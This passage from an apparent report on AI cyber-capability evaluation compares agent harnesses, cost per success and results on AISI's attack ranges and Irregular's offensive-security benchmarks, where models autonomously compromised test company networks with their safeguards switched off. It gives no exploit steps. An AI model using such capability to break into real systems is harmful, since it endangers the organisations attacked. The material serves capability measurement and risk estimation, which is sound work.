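| $10 | 4 | $88 | $22 |
| $40 | 5 | $258 | $51.60 |

On difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew. With a small budget, most of the money goes to attempts that the harness cuts off before they can succeed, and with a large one, it goes to attempts that would have failed anyway.

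AISI suggests finding the low point to estimate capability without overspending. In the example, the low point is at $10, but a $10 limit misses the fifth success, which costs an extra $170. That is fine for a company choosing an agent for routine tests. For an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out a dangerous attack at all, the fifth success may be the most important result.

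A harness can also look better or worse on cost per success than on success rate. Deng and colleagues say PentestGPT v2 is 1.8 times as cost-effective per success as earlier systems on XBOW and 1.7 times on GOAD, where it made 18% more model calls but compromised twice as many machines. Those ratios match a calculation based on the number of calls, which treats short and long calls as equally expensive. A median run cost $0.18 on an XBOW challenge, $4.20 on a single machine and $28.50 on GOAD, or about $7 for each GOAD machine compromised.

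### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI's tests use a fairly simple harness and vary the model, so they are better evidence about models than about harnesses. In tests on its earlier ranges, the agent worked in a ReAct loop from a Kali Linux machine with standard tools and a fixed budget of up to 100 million tokens. AISI says performance would probably have kept improving with a larger budget.

Models have improved quickly with this kind of set-up. On its shorter tasks, with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed 80% of the time at work that takes a human expert 16 minutes. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take at least eight hours, every time. AISI says its simple harness and token limit understate what the models can do, but they make models from different dates comparable. No harness ablation shows a change this large,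 though task length and success rate are different measures.

The ranges test longer attacks:

| Range | Model | Attempts that completed the range |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
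| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The table gives the results for a later version, which was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated open models because it hadn't tuned them for its tests.

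#### Zero Energy

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, and reported the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Earlier ranges had a planted route for the agent to find, but Zero Energy did not. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model can find and use its own route through a company network whose security design had been reviewed by experts.

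GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the time of the fastest run, which cost $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove near-perfect reliability, because a model with a 78% chance of success per run would also succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time.

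Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the main caveats:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions.
- The network had automated security controls but no people watching for intruders and responding.
- It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users.
- A configuration error gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold.

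The agents had no internet access, which makes their success more impressive. Keeping them offline was also much safer than the open connection in AISI's July incident.

The starting error matters most for interpreting the result. Neither Astra model had to break in from outside, so the test didn't show whether either could have. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

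#### What the ranges can say about harnesses

The Zero Energy results are strong evidence that a stronger model can take an agent from never succeeding to always succeeding. They also support the first position on tools, because Constantin reports that the models built or repaired their own, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. Developers have less need to supply a tool that the model can write itself, although a ready-made one may still save time.

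These results provide much less evidence about planning and memory. A run of 15 or 42 hours probably needs something outside the model to shorten or store its history. AISI compared three models but did not test the same model with and without that support, so we can't calculate Δ from its results.

The scores also make a harness's effect hard to detect. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so a better harness couldn't raise its success rate on this range. It could still reduce the 15.4 hours or the $168, so those would be the figures to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so a harness that got it halfway through the network would also score zero unless the evaluator counted partial progress.

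GPT-5.6 Sol may be the more useful model for testing harnesses. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt, all of which the harness developer controls. The Decoder notes that AISI's tests can't show whether a model fails because it lacks security skills or because it can't sustain a plan over a long attack. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy with an external planner and a state store would help separate these two causes. If it succeeded with the same token budget, its main problem was probably planning or memory. A second failure would be harder to interpret, since the new harness might be a poor fit for the model.

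To account for differences between harnesses, Irregular tried several on its FrontierCyber challenges. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever harness performed best. The challenges involve current, commonly used software and hardware, so each success is a real compromise under controlled conditions. Reporting the best result is sensible for estimating risk, because an attacker would also pick the harness that works. But it doesn't show how much the harnesses differed, and taking the highest of several noisy scores slightly overstates performance.

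In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model's success rate was well above GPT-5.6 Sol's:

| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |

Neither model solved any challenge in "Elite", the hardest FrontierCyber group. The 32-point gain on complete attacks is close to the 31 points that PentestGPT v2's full harness added to a plain shell on XBOW, but the tasks are too different to conclude that the two gains are equally valuable. If Irregular also published the score of each harness with each model, readers could see whether the gap between harnesses shrank from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.
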